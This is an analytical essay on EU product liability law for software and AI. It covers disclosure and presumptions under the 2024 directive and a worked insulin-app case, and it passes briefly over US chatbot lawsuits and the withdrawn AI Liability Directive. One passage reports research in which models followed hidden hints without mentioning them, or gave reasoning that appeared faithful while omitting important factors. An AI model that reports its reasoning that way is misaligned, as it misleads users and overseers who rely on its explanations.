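Recital 48 states the aim of helping claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". This is accurate at the start of a lawsuit, because the court presumes nothing until the claimant has shown something, but less accurate by the end. A company that withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose must disprove the defect, and it loses if the judge remains undecided. The burden of proof on that point has then moved to the company, although it could have prevented this by obeying the order.

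For Article 10(4), the answer depends on how courts apply it. The table shows when a claimant would win under three possible rules, again assuming an ordinary standard of proof of 90 per cent. The estimates are those the judge makes after hearing both sides.

| Estimated probability of a defect | Ordinary rule | "Likely" means above 50 per cent | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
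| 70 per cent | Claimant loses | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 30 per cent | Claimant loses | Claimant loses | Claimant wins |
| 5 per cent | Claimant loses | Claimant loses | Claimant loses |

The legislators wanted to avoid the result in the 30 per cent row. Under a full reversal, a manufacturer would have to pay for a product that was probably safe, because it could not prove the product safe to the high German standard. In Ireland the last two columns would be almost identical, because a reversal there changes the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

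But a court could also apply Article 10(4) in two stages, which would in effect reverse the burden of proof. Suppose the patient's evidence makes a defect 60 per cent probable and the company's evidence then reduces this to 30 per cent. If the judge considers all the evidence before deciding whether a defect is likely, the patient loses. If the judge presumes a defect from the patient's evidence and then requires the company to disprove it to the ordinary German standard, the patient wins, because the company would have to bring the probability down to 10 per cent.

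The directive's text supports both approaches. Judges must consider "all the relevant circumstances of the case" before they presume anything, which suggests that they should consider the defendant's evidence at that point. But Article 10(5) gives defendants the right to rebut every presumption, including this one, and that right would be nearly worthless if the judge had already weighed the whole defence.

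The German bill opts for a lower standard of proof in cases of excessive difficulty. Section 20 uses the usual verb for a legal presumption for non-disclosure, safety breaches, malfunctions and typical damage. For excessive difficulties it uses a different phrase, roughly "the court proceeds on the basis that", and the government explains that proof of probability is then sufficient. This fits recital 48 well. However, the bill has no separate provision on rebuttal. German civil procedure already allows a party to disprove a legal presumption, but judges will have to decide how that rule applies to something the bill does not call a presumption.

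### How a manufacturer can answer

The manufacturer can first contest the conditions by arguing that the patient's claim is not plausible, that the safety rule she relies on has nothing to do with overdoses, or that her difficulties are not excessive. The last argument is stronger if the company discloses a readable record of every dose and button press, with an explanation that an ordinary engineer can check, because the patient will then find it hard to argue that the case is too complex for her.

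If the court presumes a defect or a causal link anyway, the company can rebut the presumption. The same dose record might show that the patient entered 20 units instead of 2. Even if the pump was defective, for example because it should have refused such a dose, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation under Article 13 because of her mistake. The court may not reduce her compensation because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

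Article 11 contains the remaining defences, which the company must prove. Some are straightforward, such as that it never put the product on the market or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. Software makes two others more complicated.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence suits cases of physical wear. If the tube in the patient's pump cracked in its third year because she kept bending it, the company can argue that the tube was sound when sold.

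Under Article 11(2), the company loses this defence if the defect results from software, a software update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification within its control. It also loses the defence if the defect results from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. If an update in 2029 introduces a dosing error, the company cannot avoid liability by showing that the original program worked perfectly.

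This is a substantial change for claimants, who no longer have to prove which version of the program first contained the fault. It is also fair, since the company can still change the software and the patient usually cannot. Under recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not responsible if the owner fails to install one. A company may therefore stop supporting old products to limit its liability. But it appears to remain in control if it could still supply an update and simply chooses not to write one.

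Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart these periods. Coates's claim over a fourteen-year-old Ford would have been too late.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The test for the development risk defence is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The 1985 directive applied this test at the time the product went into circulation. The 2024 directive extends it to the period when the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers discover in 2030 how a certain type of software can corrupt dose calculations, a company that can still update its pumps in 2031 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

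The article refers to knowledge at the time of marketing "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The German bill removes this ambiguity by using the date on which the product left the manufacturer's control.

Member states may exclude the defence within limits. A state that already excludes it can keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must cover specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The state usually has to wait six months after notifying the Commission before adopting one. Germany's bill keeps the defence in general but continues to deny it to certain manufacturers of genetically modified products.

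### Objections from industry and consumers

German business groups focused on disclosure. Mondaq's *New product liability directive* explains that German civil procedure had generally imposed no disclosure duty this broad. In its submission *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued that the new duty contradicts that procedure's basic principles. The chamber feared that claimants would sue to fish for evidence and that companies would need elaborate documentation to protect themselves.

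The reply is that a claimant must present a plausible case before she sees any evidence, and that under recital 42 courts should prevent "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information. But the directive does not regulate how specific a request must be, so this protection depends largely on national judges. German law already had disclosure duties in some fields, such as competition law and medicines. The German government does not seem to expect many requests. It estimated that disclosure would cost companies about €26,000 a year and the courts of the German states about €35,000. If these figures cover all companies in Germany, they allow for very few large disputes, since a single investigation like Michael Barr's at Toyota would cost far more. The government underestimated the cost unless the chamber exaggerated the danger.

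Industry also objects to vague conditions such as "excessive difficulties" and "likely". In the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), a public register of lobbying, the BDI, Germany's main industry federation, complained of legal uncertainty and the risk of abusive lawsuits. It asked for a narrow interpretation of the new rules and better protection of trade secrets. The conditions are vague, and the first companies to face these claims will incur legal costs to establish what they mean. But South Korea's experience shows that precise conditions fail when a new type of accident does not match them. The directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments, which should gradually make the results easier to predict.

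The concern about secrets is weaker. A judge can restrict access to sensitive documents. A company that still considers disclosure too risky can refuse and accept the presumption of a defect, since it cannot reasonably expect to benefit from withholding the evidence.

The main complaint from the consumer's side is that the claimant still has too much to prove. She has to sue before she can see the evidence, and probably pay an expert to interpret it. If the evidence is inconclusive, she has to show that a defect is likely, which is hard when the product leaves no trace of its failures. A full reversal would remove these obstacles.

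The legislators answered that manufacturers are already liable without being at fault, so it is fair to leave some of the burden of proof on claimants. This is convincing where the user may have caused the accident, as in the sudden acceleration cases. It is less convincing where the claimant did nothing that could have caused the harm. A bystander hit by a machine, for example, has to meet the same conditions as its operator.

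### Which products the new law covers

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", which left products marketed on 9 December covered by neither directive, because the old one continues to cover only products marketed before that date. The legislators corrected the mistake in May 2026, but the European Parliament's summary still gives the original date.

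Which law applies depends on when a company first supplies the product on the EU market, including to a distributor. A pump that reached a wholesaler on 1 December 2026 remains under the old law even if the patient receives it the following summer. Both directives generally give claimants ten years from when the product reached the market, so they can bring new cases under the old rules until late 2036. For most of that period, courts will have to apply both laws, to machines that may look identical.

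Software updates could bring some older products under the new directive. Under recital 40, if an update substantially modifies a product, the modified product is considered to be made available or put into service at that moment. The directive could therefore cover a car from 2025 that receives such an update in 2028. The manufacturer might reply that it put the car on the market only once, in 2025, and it is not clear from the articles whether that argument would succeed.

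### Germany's new act and Austria's delay

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. In Germany, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, commented in January on the burdens for manufacturers, especially component makers. The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026). The final vote was due on 8 October, after a recommendation from the legal affairs committee (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Bundestag passed the act that month, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989.

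The government's bill followed the directive closely but was more precise on several points. Under section 19, a judge orders disclosure once the claimant has sued and made her claim plausible. Under section 20, the court presumes a defect only if the defendant disobeys such an order, so ignoring a letter from the claimant's lawyer does not trigger the presumption. To protect trade secrets, the bill borrowed the confidentiality rules of a 2019 act and allowed judges to apply them without a request. Section 23 keeps the 1989 act in force for products marketed up to and including 8 December 2026.

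The bill also excluded most medicines for human use, which remain under the Medicines Act. The directive permits this because it does not affect special liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985. Ms S., who sued over the diabetes drug Levemir, would still have to rely on the Medicines Act's right to information and its presumption about causation. The patient with the insulin pump could use the new presumptions against the pump's manufacturer, but not against the company that made the insulin.

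Austria is late in transposing the directive. Its draft was open for consultation until 12 November 2026, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A claimant normally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges will have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, but they can hardly read a set of new presumptions into it. Unless Austria's eventual act applies retroactively, someone injured there by a product marketed in mid-December may have to prove a defect under the old rules, while someone injured by the same product in Germany could use the new ones.

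## A claim over an AI system nobody can explain, worked through

An engineer can usually find out why an ordinary insulin pump delivered a particular dose by reading its code. With a machine-learned system, even the manufacturer may not be able to, because of the opacity that Burrell attributed to machine learning itself. The claim below and its figures are invented to show how the directive's presumptions would work for such a system.

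Ruth lives in Germany, has type 1 diabetes and injects insulin before meals. Her doctor gave her a formula: one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, plus one unit for every 3 mmol/L her blood sugar is above 6. In September 2028 a company launches an app that replaces such formulas. A language model on the company's servers reads her recent glucose readings and her description of the meal, writes out some reasoning and recommends a dose.

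One evening in March 2029, Ruth enters a dinner with 60 grams of carbohydrate into the app. Her blood sugar is 9, so the formula would give 7 units of insulin. The app recommends 13, and she injects them. Later that evening she loses consciousness on the stairs and breaks her hip.

The company suggests that she tapped the button twice, so the app counted her dinner twice. With 120 grams of carbohydrate, the formula gives exactly 13 units. Like pedal error in the car cases, this explanation fits everything Ruth noticed.

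### What Ruth has and what the company has

Ruth's phone shows a recommendation of 13 units at 19:12. Her glucose sensor recorded the fall in her blood sugar, the ambulance crew measured 1.9 mmol/L (below 3 is dangerous), and her medical record contains the doctor's formula. This evidence proves her injury and probably makes her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. But it doesn't establish what data reached the server or which version of the model was running. The app's history lists the dinner once, but the company says the screen merges duplicate entries.

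The company has the model, the server logs, its pre-release tests, other users' complaints and the training records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators' access determines what they can conclude. Ruth has only inputs and outputs, which the paper calls black-box access. With the server logs and the instructions given to the model, her expert could reconstruct part of what happened. Only someone with the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its training data could test whether, say, faulty training examples had caused the overdose.

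Access to files is not enough either. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure among the advantages AI companies have over people who sue them. It also describes a "Catch-22" in which a claimant cannot justify a request for evidence without already having some of it. Ruth mostly avoids this problem because her phone recorded the dose, but someone whose app showed a dose and then deleted it might not.

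The company may also have built its app on another firm's language model and never had access to the weights. The directive's disclosure rule does not apply to firms outside the lawsuit, but the directive does make the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Ruth could therefore sue the model's developer as well, and as a defendant it would have its own duty to disclose.

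### The company refuses to disclose

Suppose Ruth sues and asks for the model, the server records from that evening, the test results and any complaints about excessive doses. The company calls these trade secrets and offers a published description of its method instead.

Cen and colleagues use American criminal cases about DNA analysis software to explain why such a description may not be enough. In 21 of the 24 proceedings they examined, courts refused to order disclosure of one program's source code, sometimes because published articles already described the method. But when experts audited the code of a similar program, they found that it left out weakly informative parts of the DNA. The program's documentation did not reveal this omission, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The problem is worse with a learned model, because two training runs with nearly identical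 methods can produce models that behave differently.

The judge has options besides the description and the weights. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, the company could keep the weights on its own computers and let Ruth's expert run tests there. The expert should keep separate copies of the results. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, newspapers searched training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. Partway through the search, the programs and results stored on one of the machines were deleted. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the machines had been used.

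If the company disobeys even a limited order, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court will probably presume the causal link too, because a defect that doubles insulin doses typically causes dangerously low blood sugar. The company can rebut the presumption of a defect by proving that Ruth entered her dinner twice and that the app handled the mistake as safely as people could expect. But the best evidence of a double entry is the server record the company is withholding. Without other proof, such as a record on Ruth's phone, the company will lose if the judge remains undecided.

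### The required log does not exist

Now suppose the company obeys the order but has little to hand over, because the app never recorded what the model received or which version was running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks. This requirement applied when the app launched in September 2028. Ruth can therefore rely on the presumption for products that break a safety rule, which recital 46 extends to products without a legally required log.

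The company can answer with statistics. Suppose a study of users finds that people enter 4 meals in 10,000 twice, while tests show that the model doubles the dose for 1 meal in 10,000. A double entry is then four times as likely as a model error, and the probability that Ruth entered her meal twice is 80 per cent. If German judges require about 90 per cent, the company has not rebutted the presumption, even though its explanation is probably correct. In Ireland, where more than 50 per cent is enough, it has proved the double entry.

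This may not save the company in Ireland either. People often tap buttons twice, and an app is arguably defective if it accepts two identical dinners within a minute and doubles the dose without displaying a warning. In explaining the dose, the company would have revealed a defect that is easy to understand. It could still argue for reducing Ruth's compensation, because she injected nearly twice her usual dose without checking it.

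The presumption fits less well if the app recorded the dinner and the company later deleted the record. The AI Act requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, while Ruth has three years to sue from when she should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If she spends a year recovering first, the company may have lawfully deleted the log by then. She can reduce this risk by requesting a copy of her personal data, which includes her glucose readings and doses. EU data protection law entitles her to this copy, normally within a month, without suing.

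### When the logging duties begin

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices are high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale, and the resulting duties include logging.

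The new liability directive takes effect almost 20 months before the logging duties reach medical devices. If the company had launched its app in 2027, Ruth could not have relied on the missing log unless some other law required one. She would have had to either argue that a dosing app without records is unsafe in itself, because the company cannot detect the app's mistakes, or show that a defect was likely despite having little evidence.

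For some products the gap will last much longer. Under Article 111(2) of the amended AI Act, a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units too. An app launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logs the duties require. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements to an old model, since a significant design change would end it.

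The logging duties also depend on the product's intended purpose. A general chatbot does not become a medical device because a patient asks it for an insulin dose, so a company that never meant its chatbot for medical use would probably not have to keep these logs. The rules for medical devices may also change, as Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

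### Everything disclosed and still no explanation

In the hardest version of the case, the company discloses the model, the logs, the tests and the complaints. The logs show that the model received 60 grams once, so Ruth did not make a mistake. They also contain the model's written reasoning, which mentions that her blood sugar had risen sharply after her last two dinners. Her doctor says that such a rise might justify 8 units, but not 13. The company's engineers agree and cannot explain the difference.

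Ruth's expert must first check that the disclosed version of the model is the one Ruth used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify this as an unsolved problem for outsiders, because a provider can update a model without telling anyone. If Ruth's phone contains several hundred earlier recommendations, the expert can compare them with what the disclosed model recommends for the same meals.

The expert then gives the model the inputs from that evening 1,000 times. Both sides have agreed to call any dose above 10 units unsafe. A language model usually chooses among possible outputs partly at random, so the doses vary instead of all matching the 13 units it gave that evening. If 30 of them are unsafe, the estimated rate of unsafe doses is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.1 to 4.3 per cent.

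The 3 per cent is the chance that the model would recommend an unsafe dose to somebody in Ruth's situation. It is not the chance that the model caused her overdose, because the log already shows that it recommended 13 units. If she ate three such meals a day, she could expect an unsafe dose about every 11 days, which would be hard to defend in a product that people trust with their insulin.

A replay with no unsafe doses would be weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of unsafe doses were one in a thousand, 1,000 runs would still produce none about 37 per cent of the time. The replay might also omit something that affected the original dose, such as a message from earlier that day.

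### How reliable replay is

Even with randomness switched off, a model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same question. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites research from 2025 and attributes this to rounding errors that depend on how many requests the hardware processes together. A model that ran alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which more than 98 per cent of the output was identical when the settings were fixed. A company therefore can't treat unrepeatable behaviour as unavoidable in AI, because it could have recorded the settings or chosen hardware and software that make replay more exact.

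Replay can also show at which step the system went wrong. Shah's program returns to a chosen step, lets the model decide again and measures how often the result is still bad. It looks for the last step at which a new decision could have prevented the failure. If Ruth's app looks up the food, estimates how quickly the body will absorb it and then calculates a dose, the error may be in the estimate rather than the final calculation. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known causes, and it identified those causes, but the tests do not show how reliably it would work on a real medical app.

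A court should distinguish reconstructing a past run from replaying it on the live model. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a run from sealed records, using the answers the model gave at the time. A reconstruction can show what happened that evening, while a replay shows what the model tends to do. Ruth needs both, because a reconstruction of one dinner doesn't show how often the model makes the mistake. Differences between the two are not evidence of tampering. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that reasoning and tool choices differed between repeated runs of the same AI agent under fixed conditions, although configuration files and folders stayed the same.

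### Whether the model's reasoning can explain the dose

The company may argue that the model's written reasoning about Ruth's last two dinners shows an understandable medical judgment. The expert can test this explanation by removing those dinners from the inputs and rerunning the case. If the rate of unsafe doses falls from 3 per cent to almost zero, the dinners affected the dose. If it stays at 3 per cent, the written reasoning had little to do with the overdose.

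Research suggests courts should insist on such tests. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching its final answer, by having the model finish the problem 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark left the chance unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other AI models that read the text could not reliably pick out the steps that mattered. The test would carry over to a dosing app, but the figures may not, because the experiments used fairly small models and mostly mathematical problems.

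Du and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a hint in the question and models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that found models built for step-by-step reasoning substantially more faithful than other models, but it also describes models that appeared faithful while omitting important factors. Written reasoning is therefore a useful source of possible explanations, but poor evidence that any one of them is true.

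An investigator with the weights can instead use interpretability tools to examine the inside of the model. They can compare two versions, measure which internal patterns become active, or search for training examples that influenced an answer. These methods can find a cause that nobody would guess from the outputs. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that researchers usually design them to explain a model's behaviour in general, not to reconstruct one past incident for a court. Anthropic researchers who traced the internal steps of a language model in 2025 reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a tool suggests a cause, the expert can change that part of the model and see whether the unsafe doses disappear. A judge can understand that test without knowing how the tool works.

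### Why a wrong dose is not enough

Ruth has now proved that the model recommended nearly twice the dose she needed, but she still has to prove that the app was defective. Every way of choosing an insulin dose sometimes produces a bad one. Suppose that each year, out of every 10,000 users, 100 people who use their doctor's formula suffer severe low blood sugar, compared with 60 who use the app. Some of those 60 would have been fine with the formula. But if their injuries alone made the app defective, the company would have to withdraw a product that prevents more injuries than it causes, or pay for every injury it fails to prevent.

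But the company cannot win just by showing that its average is better. A limit blocking any dose more than 50 per cent above the formula would have stopped Ruth's overdose, and the company could have added it without understanding the model at all. If the limit would rarely block a correct dose, leaving it out is hard to justify. The missing limit is Ruth's best argument for a defect because it concerns a decision the company's engineers made, and she can prove it without explaining the 13 units.

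The European Parliament and Council support this argument in recital 32, which refers to a legitimate expectation that companies design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The company therefore can't defend itself by saying the dose surprised its engineers. But the recital does not make every surprising output a defect, and courts will have to decide how much unexpected behaviour people must tolerate. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues that the traditional tests suit products with fixed properties better than products that "behave". According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), she proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for the latter.

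Ruth might also argue that the dose was an obvious malfunction, which would create a presumption. That argument would work if the app had recommended 130 units. Because it recommended 13, the company can reply that the model is supposed to depart from the formula, and that experts needed 1,000 replays to decide whether it had gone too far.

Her remaining option is the presumption for excessive difficulties. Recital 48 mentions a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system, so the legislators seem to have had cases like hers in mind. She must still show that a defect is likely. The replay, the missing limit and any similar complaints might persuade a judge that the probability of a defect is 70 per cent, which is enough if "likely" means more than 50 per cent.

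To rebut it, the company would need evidence about the app's safety, but it would not have to explain the model. It could show that the limit would have blocked many doses that patients urgently needed, or that the expert's replay left out data that made 13 units reasonable. The development risk defence would be unlikely to succeed, because 1,000 test runs were enough to discover the defect, even though nobody can explain it.

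### One model in every phone

Ruth could also rely on the Court of Justice's reasoning in the pacemaker case, where an abnormal risk in a group of devices made each of them defective. Recital 30 of the Product Liability Directive allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. It also lists life-sustaining medical devices among the products that justify especially high expectations. A dosing app's mistakes can kill, although the app does not keep anyone alive in the way a pacemaker does.

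Software makes part of this argument easier. Every user of the app's version 4.2 uses the same model, whereas two pacemakers from the same series may have seals of different quality. Once an expert has shown that version 4.2 recommends too many unsafe doses, another patient needs to prove only that she used it. The expensive investigation would benefit everyone injured by that version, which matters when each claim is small. The argument is weaker if the model keeps learning separately from each user, because the copies then differ.

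Risk is harder to measure when a model treats people differently. Suppose that version 4.2 is dangerous only for night workers, who are one in every 1,000 users, and gives them an unsafe dose at one meal in 100. The average for all users is then one unsafe dose in 100,000 meals, which may look excellent. A court that considers only the average would find no defect, even though night workers face a serious risk every month. Tests on people like the claimant are therefore better evidence than an overall safety record. A company that tested the model only on day workers would have little to say in reply to a night worker's claim.

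### Did the app cause the injury?

Causation is easy to prove when the log shows 13 units and the formula gives 7. Suppose instead that the app recommended 9 units and that Ruth had gone running before dinner, which can also lower blood sugar. People with diabetes sometimes become unconscious even when the dose is correct. If the evidence about her evening doesn't show whether the app's recommendation caused her to lose consciousness, the court might compare how often users of the app become unconscious with how often similar people who don't use it do.

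The relative risk is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. The probability that the app caused a given user's injury is then

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk.

Suppose 100 in every 10,000 non-users suffer severe low blood sugar each year, compared with 300 in every 10,000 users. The relative risk is 3. About 100 of the users' injuries would have happened anyway and 200 are extra, so the probability that the app caused a given user's injury is 200 ÷ 300, or 67 per cent. If only 150 in every 10,000 users are injured, the relative risk is 1.5 and the probability is 50 ÷ 150, or 33 per cent.

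With a relative risk of 3, Ruth would win under an ordinary standard of more than 50 per cent. Under a German standard of 90 per cent, which would require a relative risk of 10, she would lose unless the presumption for excessive difficulties helped her. With a relative risk of 1.5, she would lose under both standards unless a court accepted the broad reading of "a likely cause" in recital 48, which includes causes with a probability below 50 per cent.

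The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise similar. If people with unstable diabetes are more likely to choose the app, app users will have more injuries even if the app is harmless. The formula can also understate the share of injuries the app caused, because the app may prevent some injuries while causing others. Suppose that it prevents 60 of the 100 injuries that would otherwise have happened, and causes 110 new ones. The total is then 150 and the relative risk is 1.5, so the formula gives 33 per cent. But the app caused 110 of the 150, or 73 per cent. This is a serious problem for AI systems that replace human judgment, because they often make different mistakes from the people they replace. Good logs would reduce it, because an expert could check in each case whether the app had recommended more insulin than the dosing formula.

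### Chatbot injury suits in the United States

American claimants have no equivalent of the presumption for excessive difficulties. Their main tool is discovery, which can reveal what a company knew about its system and which safer designs it rejected. Two lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide show how discovery works in chatbot cases.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. So the case could move on to evidence about the design. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective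 or had caused the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they did not need a presumption about what the chatbot had told him. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The case had not yet reached a jury.

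Neither family had to explain why a model chose particular words. They could argue that the company should have ended dangerous conversations or designed the chatbot to encourage less dependence, much as Ruth can argue for a limit on doses. Discovery suits such claims because companies record their design decisions in emails and test reports. Discovery is less useful when a claimant needs to know why the model produced a particular answer, since the company may have no document that explains it. Cen and colleagues found that cases often settled after courts compelled disclosure and clear flaws emerged.

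Many more suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints by eight state attorneys general and five private claims, all from one week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three suits of its own that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some of the new cases are closer to Ruth's. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man's claim that inaccurate medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The claimants in both cases would also have to show that the patient would have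 acted differently without the chatbot's advice, which replaying the model cannot establish.

Against such claims in the EU, OpenAI could also argue that a chatbot's answer about medicine is, like a page in a medical book, information, which recital 13 of the 2024 directive excludes from the definition of a product. The comparison is not very convincing, because the software generates the answer for one particular patient, and the directive treats software as a product even when it runs on a company's servers. But until a court decides the point, somebody injured by a chatbot's advice could lose before any of the presumptions apply.

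## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the 2024 product liability directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. They can't claim for purely financial losses or for sex or ethnic discrimination by a machine, and companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some sellers liable, but not a hospital that carelessly uses a machine that isn't defective.

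For these harms, claimants usually have to rely on national laws that require fault, meaning negligence or intent. Legislatures have made an exception, strict liability, for defective products and some dangerous activities. Extending it to purely financial harm would be hard because ordinary business decisions often cost people money. A bank that turns down a borrower who could not repay has done nothing wrong, even if the refusal ruins his business. Courts need a way to distinguish wrongful refusals from legitimate ones, and they usually do so by asking whether the defendant was at fault.

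A claimant who alleges that carelessness caused harm through an AI system has to prove that someone was careless, that the carelessness changed what the system did, and that what the system did caused the damage. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive*, COM(2022) 496, which would have helped the claimant prove the first two points but left the claimant to prove the third.

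### A rejected loan application

Suppose Nadia, a self-employed courier, asks a bank for €30,000 to buy a van. The bank uses an AI system that another company developed, and the system rejects her within seconds, without any employee looking at her application. She meets all the bank's published conditions. She borrows from another lender and pays €3,000 more in interest. She suspects that the bank gave the system data about her shopping, which has nothing to do with whether she will repay a loan.

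Product liability law can't help someone who has lost only money, but the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 might have. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it would have covered any type of damage that national law compensates and any type of victim, including companies.

The proposed directive would have applied to Nadia only because the system made the decision. If a loan officer had rejected her after reading the system's advice, the directive would not have covered her claim. The Commission reasoned that a claimant can then trace the damage to a human decision, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. That reasoning is doubtful if the officer follows nearly every recommendation. A bank could also have escaped the new rules by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the system suggests.

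### Disclosure before the lawsuit

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Nadia could have used Article 3 of the proposal. She would first have had to ask the bank or the developer for the evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before she sued, as long as she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The 2024 directive does not offer this earlier access. It would have been useful to both sides, since Nadia might have dropped the matter if she had learned that the bank used only relevant data.

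Once she had sued the bank, the court could also have ordered the developer to disclose evidence, if she had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the bank. The court could have ordered the bank to preserve its records. The proposal's limits on disclosure and protection for trade secrets were much like those in the 2024 directive.

If the bank then disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have had to presume the breach of the duty of care that Nadia wanted the evidence to prove. The bank could have rebutted this presumption. Refusing her first request, before any court order, would not have triggered the presumption.

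### The presumed link

Under Article 4, courts would have had to presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the case met three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved, or the court had presumed under Article 3, that the defendant breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this breach had influenced the output.
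3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

For high-risk systems, the proposal tied fault to the AI Act. A claimant suing a business that used such a system could prove that the business had ignored the instructions, failed to monitor the system or suspend it when necessary, or given it data irrelevant to its purpose. Nadia would have relied on the rule about irrelevant data. If she had sued a developer, she would have had to prove that it had breached the Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy and security, or had failed to correct or withdraw a system that broke the rules.

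The bank might have argued that the rule on relevant data protects people from discrimination, not from higher interest payments. Nadia could have replied that the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because a refusal can deny people money they need. Her argument seems better, but the proposal's only examples involved physical injury. A developer's failure to file documents with the authorities, for instance, would not have supported the presumption in an injury claim.

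The European Commission did not define "reasonably likely", and a low threshold would have made the presumption very powerful in some countries. Suppose the bank no longer has the exact data it used for Nadia, but tests the system on 100 similar applicants. The system rejects 20 of them without the shopping data, and the same 20 plus 5 more with it. The chance that the shopping data caused Nadia's rejection is then 5 in 25, or 20 per cent, and without a presumption she would lose her case in every country.

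There is a 20 per cent probability that the shopping data made a difference. If a court considered that reasonably likely, the bank would have to disprove the link. It can show with 80 per cent probability that the data made no difference, which is enough under the Irish standard of proof but not under a German standard of about 90 per cent. The proposal left the standard of proof to national law, so the same evidence could have led to opposite results.

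### When the presumption would not apply

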